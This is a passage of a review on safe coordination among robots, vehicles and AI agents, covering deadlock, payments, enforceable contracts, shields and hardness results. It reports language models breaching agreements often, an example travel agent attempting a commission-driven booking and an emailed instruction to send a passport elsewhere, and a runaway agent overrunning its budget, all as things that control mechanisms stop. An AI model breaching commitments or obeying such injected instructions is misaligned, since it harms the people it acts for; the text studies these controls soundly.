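The safety proof is an induction over time steps. Every car starts with a safe fallback. The protocol lets a car take only actions that avoid a collision now and preserve everyone's fallback. The fallback always meets both conditions, so every car always has a permitted action, and no two cars ever collide, however dense the traffic.

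The proof holds only if all the cars follow the same protocol and move according to the same known model. Each car must know the position, speed, intention and token count of every car in the region around it, and messages must be free of errors. Every junction must have traffic lights, and there can be no pedestrians or cyclists. Cai and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to other types of vehicle, but they have not yet done this.

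The progress proof also requires that roads have at most two lanes in each direction and that traffic be sparse. The number of cars N must satisfy N < M − 1, where M is the number of cells outside the junctions in the smallest loop of road. Otherwise cars could fill the loop, each waiting for the one ahead to move. If M is 20, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars in the entire network, even if the network is the size of a city.

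Cai and colleagues note that this bound assumes the worst possible placement of cars and destinations. They simulated each of three maps 100 times, with more cars than the bound allows, and saw no collisions or deadlock. On average, 77% of cars reached their destinations within 250 steps on a straight road, but only 36% and 43% did so on two city grids. New cars kept entering, so some had little time to arrive. The results suggest that deadlock is rarer than the bound implies, but they do not show that traffic flows well.

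### When every agent gives way

Robots that share a constraint can also block one another. If the two robots on the line have to swap places, they slow down as h shrinks and never pass, even though each meets its share. Robots can get stuck this way even in an open hall. When two robots face each other exactly, the permitted action closest to driving straight ahead is to stand still, because a step to either side would be no closer to the intended motion. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves why such symmetrical arrangements are prone to deadlock.

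A common remedy for deadlock is to give the robots a small random push. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) argues that the same filter may lead them straight back into deadlock, and that the push itself may be unsafe. Its method instead makes the robots circle each other at a safe distance until they have swapped places, then sends them on to their goals. The paper proves that they do not get stuck again, but demonstrates the method with only two and three robots.

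Preventing the deadlock is often better. Suppose two robots, each 1 metre long, are both 4 metres from a doorway and approaching it at 1 m/s. The first will clear the doorway in 5 seconds. If the second slows to 0.8 m/s, it will arrive just as the doorway becomes free. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) and *LIVEPOINT* (2025) use this idea. Each robot watches for signs of a coming deadlock and makes the smallest change of speed that prevents it, without leaving its path or consulting a central controller.

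A central controller can rule out deadlock for a larger group. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) consider robots whose corridors cross in one place. They define deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, the controller is not commanding any of them to move, and none has cleared the crossing. Their controller minimises an objective function that includes a yielding matrix, a table of numbers that set preferences for who gives way to whom. If the entry for robot 1 towards robot 2 is lower than the reverse entry, robot 1 tends to accelerate less. Because these are only preferences, the robots can still cross in a different order when the situation calls for it.

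Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on the matrix and on the robots' ordinary controllers under which no deadlock can exist. The matrix breaks the symmetry early by making the robots begin to yield before the safety constraint forces them to. But one controller must again know the state of every robot and choose all their accelerations. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sah and Keshavan offer a comparable guarantee for robots that choose their own actions, and both leave deadlock to future work.

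### Fair turns and fair shares

The tokens prevent one car from always waiting while the rest of the group keeps moving. A car gains tokens as it keeps losing and returns to zero when it makes progress, so a waiting car eventually has the highest count. This fairness is modest because the count measures waiting, not need. An ambulance that has just arrived would lose to a delivery van that has waited for one step. A yielding matrix could favour the ambulance, but somebody would have to decide whose journey matters more.

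Dividing the duty equally left robots without a permitted action more often than any other split, although it seems fair. Dividing it by capability puts the burden on the most agile robots, and when Kim and colleagues tried their method on five real robots, the more manoeuvrable ones did make larger detours. This hardly matters when one owner runs the whole fleet, because that owner cares about the total detour. If the robots have different owners, the owner of an agile robot bears longer detours because other owners' robots are less agile. An owner could also gain by overstating a bid or waiting time, and the safety and progress proofs don't establish any incentive to report honestly.

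## Enforceable agreements between agents with different owners

When agents do not share a goal, others can rely on an agent's promise only if the agent gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, or cannot break it. Payments can make keeping the promise more beneficial, and technical blocks can prevent the agent from breaking it. Most of the work below calls such enforceable agreements "contracts".

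### Payments that change the best choice

Suppose robots from two companies, A and B, meet in a shared corridor, and each can drive carefully or rush. The table lists payoffs from an example in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), interpreted here as euros per meeting, with A's first.

| A's robot | B's robot | No agreement | Fine of €1.50 for rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
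| Careful | Careful | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Careful | Rushes | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Rushes | Careful | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Rushes | Rushes | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without an agreement, A loses less by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A loses nothing instead of €1, and if B rushes, A loses €2 instead of €3. The same is true for B, so both rush and lose €2 each, although they would lose €1 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforceable promise to be careful would not help, because each company would still lose less by breaking it.

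Suppose a company whose robot rushes must pay the other €1.50. If both rush, the payments cancel. If B is careful, A loses €1 by being careful and €1.50 by rushing. If B rushes, A loses €1.50 by being careful and €2 by rushing. A should therefore be careful in either case, and the same holds for any fine above €1. Both companies have reason to sign, since each then loses €1 per meeting instead of €2.

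This assumes that somebody notices every offence. If a sensor catches only half of them, a fine of €1.50 costs an offender €0.75 on average, and rushing is profitable again. The fine would have to exceed €2 to deter it.

### When payments lead to the best joint outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, agents act step by step, and the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. An agreement specifies payments between the agents for each state and joint action, plus a payment on signing. The payments always sum to zero. One agent proposes an agreement, and it takes effect only if all the others accept.

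The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no agent could gain by deviating alone, in any state. It states that in every such equilibrium, the agents maximise their total reward. Three conditions matter:

- Every agent observes the full state.
- The same agent always makes the proposal.
- The agents can agree on any payments up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. This is the most an agent could earn in a whole run. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, it is 100.

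The proof starts from the fact that the other agents will reject any agreement that leaves them worse off than having none. So the proposer can keep at most the highest possible total payoff minus what the others would get without an agreement. It can reach this limit by proposing large penalties for any departure from the best joint plan and setting the signing payments so that the others get exactly what they would have without an agreement. Because the proposer keeps the rest, it wants the total to be as large as possible.

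The proposer therefore takes the entire gain. In the corridor, A could demand €1 per meeting for signing. B would lose €2, as before, and A would lose nothing. Limiting the payments can make the result fairer but may lower the agents' total payoff. The total can also fall short of the best possible if several agents are allowed to make proposals.

The theorem is about maximising reward, so it ensures safety only if the rewards reflect the harm. In their traffic example, Christoffersen and colleagues leave collisions to separate controllers. An ambulance approaches a merge behind several slower cars. For each time step before getting through, the ambulance loses 100 in reward and each car loses 1. The cars gain nothing by giving way, so they would not sign an agreement that only prescribed actions. The ambulance can instead offer to pay each car according to how far behind the car is when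 the ambulance merges. This lets the ambulance pay to go first, whereas in the protocol with tokens it could lose to a van that had waited one step.

### Tests with learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents on this merge and four other games. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only while an agent cleans a nearby river, and an agreement sets a payment for each piece of rubbish removed. The comparisons included agents trained selfishly, agents that could give each other rewards without an agreement, and a joint learner that chose all agents' actions to maximise their total reward.

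In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with agreements reached the best total at every group size. In the more complex games, ordinary training sometimes failed because agents had to learn which agreements to sign before they knew how they would behave under them. A two-stage method solved this by first training the agents under random agreements and then letting them choose. Agents trained this way matched or beat the joint learner in almost all of these games. The exception was a two-agent game on a field so large that the agents hardly met, where selfish training did best.

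The researchers designed the form of every agreement by hand and let the agents settle only a single number, such as the size of the fine. The researchers also changed the agents' rewards directly, so no agent could refuse to pay. The results therefore show what agents do under perfect enforcement.

### Tests with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared payments with other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Six language models, released in 2024 and 2025, played four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the payment tests, each model proposed an agreement, the models voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if every model accepted it.

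In the table, 0% is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff if everybody does. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners who can see past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
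| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Payments | 80% | 100% |

Payments did best in the mixed population, partly because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Tewolde and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with full cooperation exists, but success is not guaranteed because there is another equilibrium in which everybody rejects the agreement and nobody cooperates. The games were also small, with known payoffs, and the software made every payment automatically.

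Without enforcement, language models often break agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated a catering agreement and then carried it out over several simulated weeks. The models breached in 16–90% of episodes, and still did so when the agreement was easy to fulfil. When prompts told them not to breach or gave them institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%, but the models also earned considerably less. For a safety promise, even a 2.8% breach rate would be far too high.

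Agents can also sign agreements with poor terms. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models playing buyers and sellers reached agreement easily on 160 tasks. But Claude's agreements came close to the largest possible joint gain in only 21.2% of cases, and 8.5% were both efficient and fair. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 14.5% and 8.1%.

### Actions that need a proof

A fine comes after the harm, and it does not stop an agent that is faulty, is controlled by a hacker, or gains more from the breach than it pays. A technical block prevents the forbidden action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes such a block for AI agents that act through software tools, for example to send documents or make payments.

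In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Under the agreement, the agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. For each tool use, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action satisfies these constraints, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

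The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let C(s) mean that the recorded state s satisfies the constraints, and let D(s, s′) mean that state s′ can occur during the action if it starts in s. The agent sees only part of the state. For every s that satisfies C and matches what it sees, it must prove that

D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

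The first half rules out actions that the model does not cover. The second half requires the constraints to hold in every outcome that the model allows, including those that depend on hidden information. Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a hotel that may charge up to €1,100. The total cannot exceed €2,000, so a proof exists. If the hotel may charge up to €1,200, no proof exists, even if the actual bill would have been lower.

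The agent in the example tries to book a partner hotel that pays its agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, and when the agent requests one, it gets a 5. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. Both actions are forbidden, and both fail because the agent cannot provide a proof, even though the Airlock detects neither the conflict of interest nor the fraud. When the agent can prove that the trip is booked and the visa granted, it receives the fee without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

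A shield's designers must work out all the safe actions in advance, but here the agent has to justify only the action it wants to take. The agent must find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it, and nobody has to trust the agent.

### What the proof guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protection the parties agreed on holds throughout the agreement, whatever the agent tries. A computer has checked their proofs. The argument is again an induction, in which the agreement starts in a permitted state and every action preserves the constraints. The argument needs seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well.

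| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets through a false proof about the budget |
| The models cover everything that can happen during an action | A booking adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| The Airlock starts in a permitted state and keeps the constraints between actions | A price change takes the total over the limit while the agent is thinking |
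| The Airlock's software runs as specified | It checks one booking and carries out another |
| The records remain true of the world | The hotel charges more than the records show |
| The constraints express the intended protection | A bad hotel has a high rating |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent sends the passport by another route |

Some of these assumptions are easier to justify than others. Engineers can examine a small proof checker once and reuse it for every agreement. But the assumption that a hotel or payment company will behave as its model predicts depends on an outside business. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest building reusable modules for common services and recording who is responsible for each assumption.

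The guarantee also does little to ensure progress. If the agent cannot find a proof in time, it cannot act, and the agreement may end with a refund. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested whether agents can find proofs quickly and cheaply enough for everyday use.

The paper covers one agent under one agreement and leaves several agents with shared resources to a second paper. That extension matters in the aisle example because the model for robot 1's action "enter" must include everything robot 2 might do in the meantime. If robot 2 is free to enter, robot 1 cannot prove that entering is safe and must wait, as in worst-case analysis. If a similar block enforces robot 2's promise to stay out, robot 1's model can leave out the possibility of robot 2 entering, and robot 1 can prove that its own entry is safe.

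### Budgets that stop an agent

Simple limits can be enforced without proofs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a team of AI agents in which two got stuck asking each other for clarification, running up a $47,000 bill over eleven days before anyone noticed. The paper proposes a contract that specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, budget and time limit, what counts as success, and when the agent must stop. A monitor outside the agent tracks its resource use and halts the agent when it reaches a limit.

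An agent may hand part of its task to other agents, but the budgets it gives them must not add up to more than its own. For example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) could keep 10,000 in reserve and give three helpers 30,000 each. The helpers can divide their budgets under the same rule, so further delegation can't increase the total.

In one experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a budget and at most three rounds of revision, they used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem and solved 52.9% of the problems. With no budget and up to six rounds, they used an average of 34,606 tokens and solved 60.0%. The difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but with such a small sample, the limits may well have reduced how many the agents could solve.

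In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics. The budgets handed out never exceeded the total, which the software that assigns them can ensure with simple arithmetic. The monitor stopped one runaway agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, but only after the agent had used 56,000. The monitor can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not the one that breaks the limit. If no single call can use more than m tokens, a designer can prevent overruns by stopping the agent once it has fewer than m left.

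An overrun of this kind costs money, which a reserve can cover. The same method would not be enough for a robot that must never enter an occupied aisle, because even one violation is unacceptable. The Airlock avoids this problem by requiring a bound on the outcome before the action starts.

### Competing drones in the same sky

Drone traffic management applies a technical block between competing companies. An operator plans each flight as a series of volumes, which are regions of airspace with a start and an end time. Two flights conflict if their volumes overlap in both space and time. Service providers, which may be the drone companies themselves, exchange these plans and resolve overlaps before take-off. ASTM International's standard F3548-21, published in 2021, sets out how they do this.

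The providers share an index that records where each of them has plans, but not the details of those plans. A provider that wants to add a flight looks up which plans might overlap with it and asks the other providers for the details. Each plan's details come with a code for its current version, and the provider must submit the current codes of all these plans to register the flight. If two providers try to register overlapping flights at the same moment, the index accepts one and rejects the other, because the second provider does not yet have the code for the first one's plan. The robots in the aisle got into trouble because neither knew what the other was choosing, but a provider cannot register a flight without the current details of the plans that might overlap with it.

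The index checks only that a provider has received the other plans. The provider must still compare the volumes and move or delay its flight if they overlap. Regulators decide who has priority. Under the European Union's Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, certain special operations go first, and flights of equal priority are handled in order of request. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed Wing and Zipline to make deliveries in the same airspace near Dallas using shared flight plans.

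The block applies only to plans. Wind or a fault can still push a drone out of its volume, and its provider must then warn the others. Drones still need a way to avoid each other in flight.

### Does central authority return as the enforcer?

Enforceable agreements need someone to collect the fines, run the Airlock, halt agents that reach their limits, and keep the index of flights. Critics can therefore argue that such agreements only move the central authority elsewhere. The theorem on payments assumes that no agent can avoid paying, which requires a perfect enforcer.

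Defenders can reply that an enforcer needs less information than a rule-writer. A central designer would have to know what a delay costs each company to set a good right-of-way rule for the corridor. The enforcer only needs to detect who rushed and transfer €1.50, because the companies know their own costs and can agree on the amount. Similarly, the Airlock does not need the ability to plan a trip, and the index does not need a drone's destination.

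An enforcer with such a narrow task is also easier to check. The Airlock's software is open, and both parties can verify which program is running before they sign, using a technique called remote attestation, so anybody can host it. Several drone service providers can likewise run synchronised copies of the index, so no single company has to control it.

This reply is convincing for payments and bookings but weaker for physical safety. The enforcer must be able to tell who broke the agreement. If two robots knock over a shelf and the sensors record only the result, the enforcer doesn't know whom to fine. Christoffersen and colleagues show that payments can depend on states alone if the enforcer can tell from each state who departed from the plan, but otherwise the enforcer has to observe the actions too. The Airlock also needs models of what each action can do. These can be short for a hotel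 booking, but for robots in an aisle they must describe how all the robots move, which is much of what the designer of a central filter has to know.

Even an enforcer that knows little can do a lot of damage. If the Airlock fails, for example, it could lose the passport and the money. The reply shows that the parties can use a simpler authority than a central controller, but they still have to trust it.

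Some cooperation needs no enforcer. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, models that met the same partner repeatedly cooperated fairly often, because each could punish the other later. This worked much less well when partners changed, as they do on a public road. And if the first breach is a serious crash, the threat of future punishment has already failed to prevent the harm.

### Cases the agreement leaves open

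No agreement covers everything. A travel agreement might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. An agent could then prove every step correct and still deliver a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could look for such outcomes before the parties sign and ask whether they are acceptable.

Language models do not reliably plan for unexpected events on their own. The catering agreements studied by Sajja and colleagues had to account for changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Unless instructed to, the models did not add clauses for such events that could have improved the agreement. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings reached agreements that benefited both sides.

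One remedy is to let someone interpret the agreement when a case arises that it doesn't clearly settle. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compare two ways to do this in a board game where players must pay for each other's moves. In one version, a language model turns the negotiated terms into a list of squares and payments, both players approve it, and software carries it out. In the other, a language model acts as judge, rereading the whole negotiation every turn and deciding whether the agreement covers the proposed move. They find that agreements can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

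The list is predictable but covers only what is on it. The judge can handle vague terms, but it then decides what the players owe each other, so the claim that enforcement requires little knowledge no longer holds. The Airlock allows limited judgement by letting the parties appoint an expert in advance, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, to answer questions like whether a hotel is good enough. The Airlock records each answer so that the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a favourable one. But a hotel could still write its description to sway the model.

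Safety also depends on what happens when nobody can decide. The Airlock refuses any action without a proof, which is a sensible default for a payment. But a moving vehicle cannot do nothing, so an agreement between vehicles needs a fallback for the cases it leaves undecided.

### Harm to people outside the agreement

An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still harm others. Suppose companies A and B agree to run their robots through the corridor in close convoys. This saves each of them €1 per trip, but a third company's robots have to wait, which costs it €5. A and B will both sign, although the three companies together lose €3. The theorem on payments does not rule this out, because the total it uses includes only the rewards of agents that take part and can refuse. If the third company could join the negotiation, it could pay the other two to keep the corridor open, but a pedestrian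 in the same corridor does not have that option.

Better enforcement makes this problem worse because it makes harmful agreements as reliable as useful ones. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Ciliberto and colleagues note that binding commitments can also make threats more credible, and suggest that some agreements should require disclosure or extra approval before an Airlock enforces them. The parties have little reason to impose such limits on themselves, so someone else has to set them as common rules.

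## Does dividing the problem make large groups tractable?

Designers who set rules, contracts or shares of responsibility for a group of agents have to check before deployment that these keep the group safe. Supporters of contracts argue that this is feasible for large groups only if designers can check one agent at a time. Supporters of central filters can reply that the danger lies in what agents do together, so designers must eventually check the whole group.

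Computing a central filter for n agents with k states each may require going through all kⁿ joint states. If each agent's safety depends only on itself and m neighbours, designers can instead solve n problems of kᵐ⁺¹ states each. For the ten robots on a floor of 100 cells, with one neighbour each, that is 10 × 100², or 100,000 states, instead of 10²⁰. But if every agent depends on all the others, each of the ten problems is as large as the original.

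This growth is a problem even for small groups. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to compute a central shield for more than two robots on simple grid maps. They also tried giving each block of 3 by 3 cells its own shield, which monitors only the robots inside that block. In tests with two robots, the block shields prevented every collision, and the robots learned about as well as with a central shield. Brorholt and colleagues object that this approach saves much effort only if very few agents ever interact.

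### What the hardness theorems rule out

The joint model has size kⁿ, but that does not mean every method has to build it. Theorems about the difficulty of the problem itself support stronger conclusions, but they are easy to overstate.

In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied whether a computer could write the programs for a distributed system. The computer is given a list of processors, the connections between them, and a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. It must produce a finite-state program for each processor so that together they meet the requirement whatever inputs arrive from outside. They proved that this problem is undecidable even for two processors that work independently of each other, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

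A computer can still check whether given finite-state programs meet a requirement. It could therefore try all programs with one state, then all those with two, and so on, until it found a solution. If none existed, it might search forever. So the theorem doesn't prevent engineers from finding safe programs for a particular group.

The problem is also decidable for some arrangements of processors, including pipelines and rings. It becomes undecidable when two processors each know something about the outside world that the other does not. Communication can also make the problem decidable. In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures*, Genest, Gimbert and colleagues (2012) let processes exchange everything they know about the past whenever they act together. The problem is then decidable if the links between the processes form a tree, but the computation required grows as a tower of exponentials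 as high as the tree. For a tree of height three, it grows like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies a more limited problem. The agents act for a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states, and the designer knows the probability of every outcome. The problem is to decide whether some choice of policies earns an expected reward of at least K.

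| Who sees what | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the full state | P-complete |
| One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents each see part of the state | NEXP-complete |
| Three or more agents each see part, and together they see everything | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve the first problem in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Known exact methods for the second take exponential time in the worst case. The last two provably have no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The model's size already counts joint states, so this difficulty comes on top of the growth in kⁿ.

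The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct floor, for example because they clash at a shared edge. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a correct floor, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

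The theorem is about rewards, but this argument also applies to safety because the agents must avoid the penalty with certainty. However, it concerns the worst case over all possible models, and few warehouse problems have the structure of a tiling puzzle. If every robot can always stop safely, then having them all stop is a safe set of policies, and the hard part is finding a safe set that also gets work done.

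Taken alone, these results favour the central filter. Planning takes time polynomial in the number of joint states when all agents share a complete view, but it becomes much harder when they have to act on separate views. With contracts, designers avoid this difficulty by looking only for solutions in which each agent keeps a simple promise, and they accept that they may miss others.

### One shield for a column of cars

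Brorholt and colleagues report the strongest measurements in favour of dividing the problem. They computed shields for a column of cars behind a lead car that speeds up and slows down at random. Once a second, each following car brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² or keeps its speed. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both are damaged and come to a standstill.

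Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. No shield can protect this gap for any following car except the last, because the car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and once damaged, it cannot avoid a collision with the car ahead. Letting the car see the gap behind it would not help.

A chain of guarantees solves the problem. The last car's shield guarantees a safe gap to the car ahead without relying on any other car. The next car's shield can then assume that nothing will hit the car from behind, and it guarantees its own gap in turn, and so on up to the front. No shield relies on a guarantee from the car ahead, so each one still allows for anything that car might do. The method therefore combines a contract with the car behind and worst-case analysis of the car in front.

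For three cars, two of them controlled, the computation of a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. At that rate, it would have taken more than 16 days. Brorholt and colleagues then made the problem smaller by reducing the largest permitted gap from 200 to 50 metres. Computing the central shield then took 78 minutes, about 1,560 times as long as the 3 seconds needed for the contract-based shields.

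With the full 200 metres, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds to compute. Since the following cars all have the same sensors and the same task, the same shield served all nine controlled cars in a column of ten. A longer column would need no further computation.

The promises also made learning easier. Since no car can be hit from behind, what a car observes depends only on the cars ahead, so the researchers could train the cars one at a time from the front. The training objective was to minimise the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds.

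| Method | Cost | Guaranteed safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices within the shields | 71,871 | Yes |
| Cars trained one at a time within the shields | 26,435 | Yes |
| MAPPO, a standard learning method, without shields (best run) | 16,854 | No |

The shielded cars kept an average gap of about 29 metres, and those in the best MAPPO run about 19, assuming each car measures its gap once a second. The MAPPO cars drove closer together at the risk of a crash. Other MAPPO runs often ended with costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties for unsafe driving. A single learner trained to choose all nine cars' actions within the shields did only slightly better than random choice. With three actions per car, it had 3⁹, or 19,683, joint actions to choose from.

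### A chemical plant

In the second test, the agents depend on one another in a more complicated way. They are ten production units, each with a storage tank, that pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the tanks of units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Each unit observes only its own tank and a shared clock. Each has nine possible actions, so the plant has about 3.5 billion joint actions.

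Unit 9 cannot meet its guarantee alone, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes, so the units that feed it must have something left. The researchers therefore required every unit to guarantee that it never runs empty, starting with units 1 to 3, which depend on no other unit. This is stricter than the original requirement and rules out some safe behaviour, but it makes separate shields possible. Two shields, one for units with a single outflow and one for units with two, covered the whole plant and took less than a second to compute, whereas a central shield was infeasible to compute.

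Learning one unit at a time again worked well, reducing the cost of buying material to 172, compared with 292 for a single learner that controlled all the units and 291 for the best result from MAPPO without shields.

These results depend on people to write the promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art", and the reported times do not include it. The promises must also form a chain, which excludes cases where two robots each need the other to keep out of the way. Training one agent at a time does not always produce the best outcome for the group, since each agent minimises only its own cost.

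### Splitting a central shield

If nobody knows which promises the agents should make to each other, a computer can try to derive separate lists of allowed actions for each agent from a central shield. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis take this approach in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because computing separate shields directly may be undecidable in some cases, and is related to the problem that Pnueli and Rosner studied.

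For each state of the central shield, and each observation the agents may make in it, the algorithm picks one safe joint action and puts each agent's part on that agent's menu. It then goes through the remaining actions one by one, adding an action only if every combination with the other agents' menus is safe. In the aisle, it might start from (0,0). It can add 1 to agent 1's menu because (1,0) is safe, but it must then reject 1 for agent 2 because this would permit (1,1), which is unsafe. This gives agent 1 the right of way. Agent 2 would have had it if the algorithm had started from (0,1), so an arbitrary first choice can decide who gives way.

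The agents must also be able to tell which set of allowed actions applies. Suppose each agent controls a water valve and can see the flow through all the valves, but not whether the others are open. Water does not always flow through an open valve, so when an agent sees no flow through another valve, it cannot tell whether that valve is closed or the water has stopped for a moment. If the shield allows different actions in these two cases, the agent does not know what it may do. The algorithm therefore also rejects actions that would create this ambiguity.

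When the central shield already consists of separate menus and has no ambiguity, the agents lose no freedom when it is split. Otherwise, they may lose some freedom, but they always keep at least one safe joint action. In the experiments, agents with split shields were always safe and performed about as well as agents with a central shield.

Decomposing a central shield saves no design time, because someone must compute it first. A coarse model can help. For collision avoidance, Melcer and colleagues model only the agents' relative positions and leave out walls and rewards. Their method also requires all agents to have the same information about the state. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), they acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet this requirement. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement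 Learning*, they show how to learn a shield without a model or a safety specification, but the agents must still cooperate and see everything.

### Checking circular promises all at once

Adalat and colleagues allow promises to depend on one another in a circle, and they search for the promises by computer. Their method first turns each promise into a monitor, a small state machine that detects when an agent has broken the promise. It then combines every state of the environment with every combination of the monitors' states.

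The method then removes combinations until no more need to be removed (a fixed point), as in the computation of a central filter. It removes any combination in which an agent has already broken its promise or the agents have no suitable set of menus. A set of menus is suitable if no menu is empty and the group stays within the remaining combinations whatever each agent picks from its own menu. A contract passes if the starting state has not been removed and the promises together imply the safety requirement.

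The circularity is harmless because the computation checks all the promises together. If every promise is intact now, any choice from the menus leaves them all intact at the next step, so by induction they stay intact.

However, this computation is no smaller than the one for a central filter. A single safe joint action counts as a set of one-entry menus, so the computation keeps exactly the combinations that a central filter for the same promises would keep. The monitors make the problem larger, because an environment with S states and n monitors with q states each can produce up to S × qⁿ combinations. The agents no longer need a central controller while they act, but designers must do a central computation before deployment and repeat it for every contract they consider.

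Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. In three of them, shields that guard against everything the other agents might do cannot enforce the requirement.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Independent shields possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep safe gaps | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | Avoid deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
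| Level-Based Foraging | Never try to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | Keep a way back for the runner | 2 | 1 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders could leave at any time, the runner could never safely go through. The certified contract therefore requires each holder not to leave its plate until the runner reaches the goal.

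Where independent shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team. This is good evidence that contracts preserve useful behaviour, but little evidence about large groups, because the tests had only two or three agents. The version of Car Platoon tested had two controlled cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20, far smaller ranges than Brorholt and colleagues used. The reported training times also leave out the time needed to find and certify the contracts.

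The search also becomes harder as agents are added, because the number of possible contracts grows exponentially. With 64 possible promises per agent, two agents have 4,096 possible contracts, but ten agents have more than 10¹⁸. Adalat and colleagues limited the search to about 4,000 or 12,000 contracts in most environments, so the largest numbers in the table reflect these limits. They leave better search methods to future work.

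Circular promises can sometimes be handled without a computation for the whole group. Tan and colleagues' negotiation scheme did this for the ring of heated rooms, though it may need to merge subsystems in harder cases.

### Checking finished programs

Designers may already have a program for each agent and want to check whether the programs work together. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) presents contracts for this task that also cover goals an agent can meet to varying degrees.

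In their example, two trucks bring goods to a building site and a third vehicle films it. After each call, at least one truck and the camera vehicle must arrive in time. This shared task makes up half the total score, and each vehicle's own goals make up a sixth. A truck scores ½ on its own goals if it travels in bad weather, and 0 if it stops taking regular breaks at its base. If calls and bad weather never end, the best possible total is 5/6. The trucks can reach it by each scoring ½, or by one scoring 0 so that the other scores 1.

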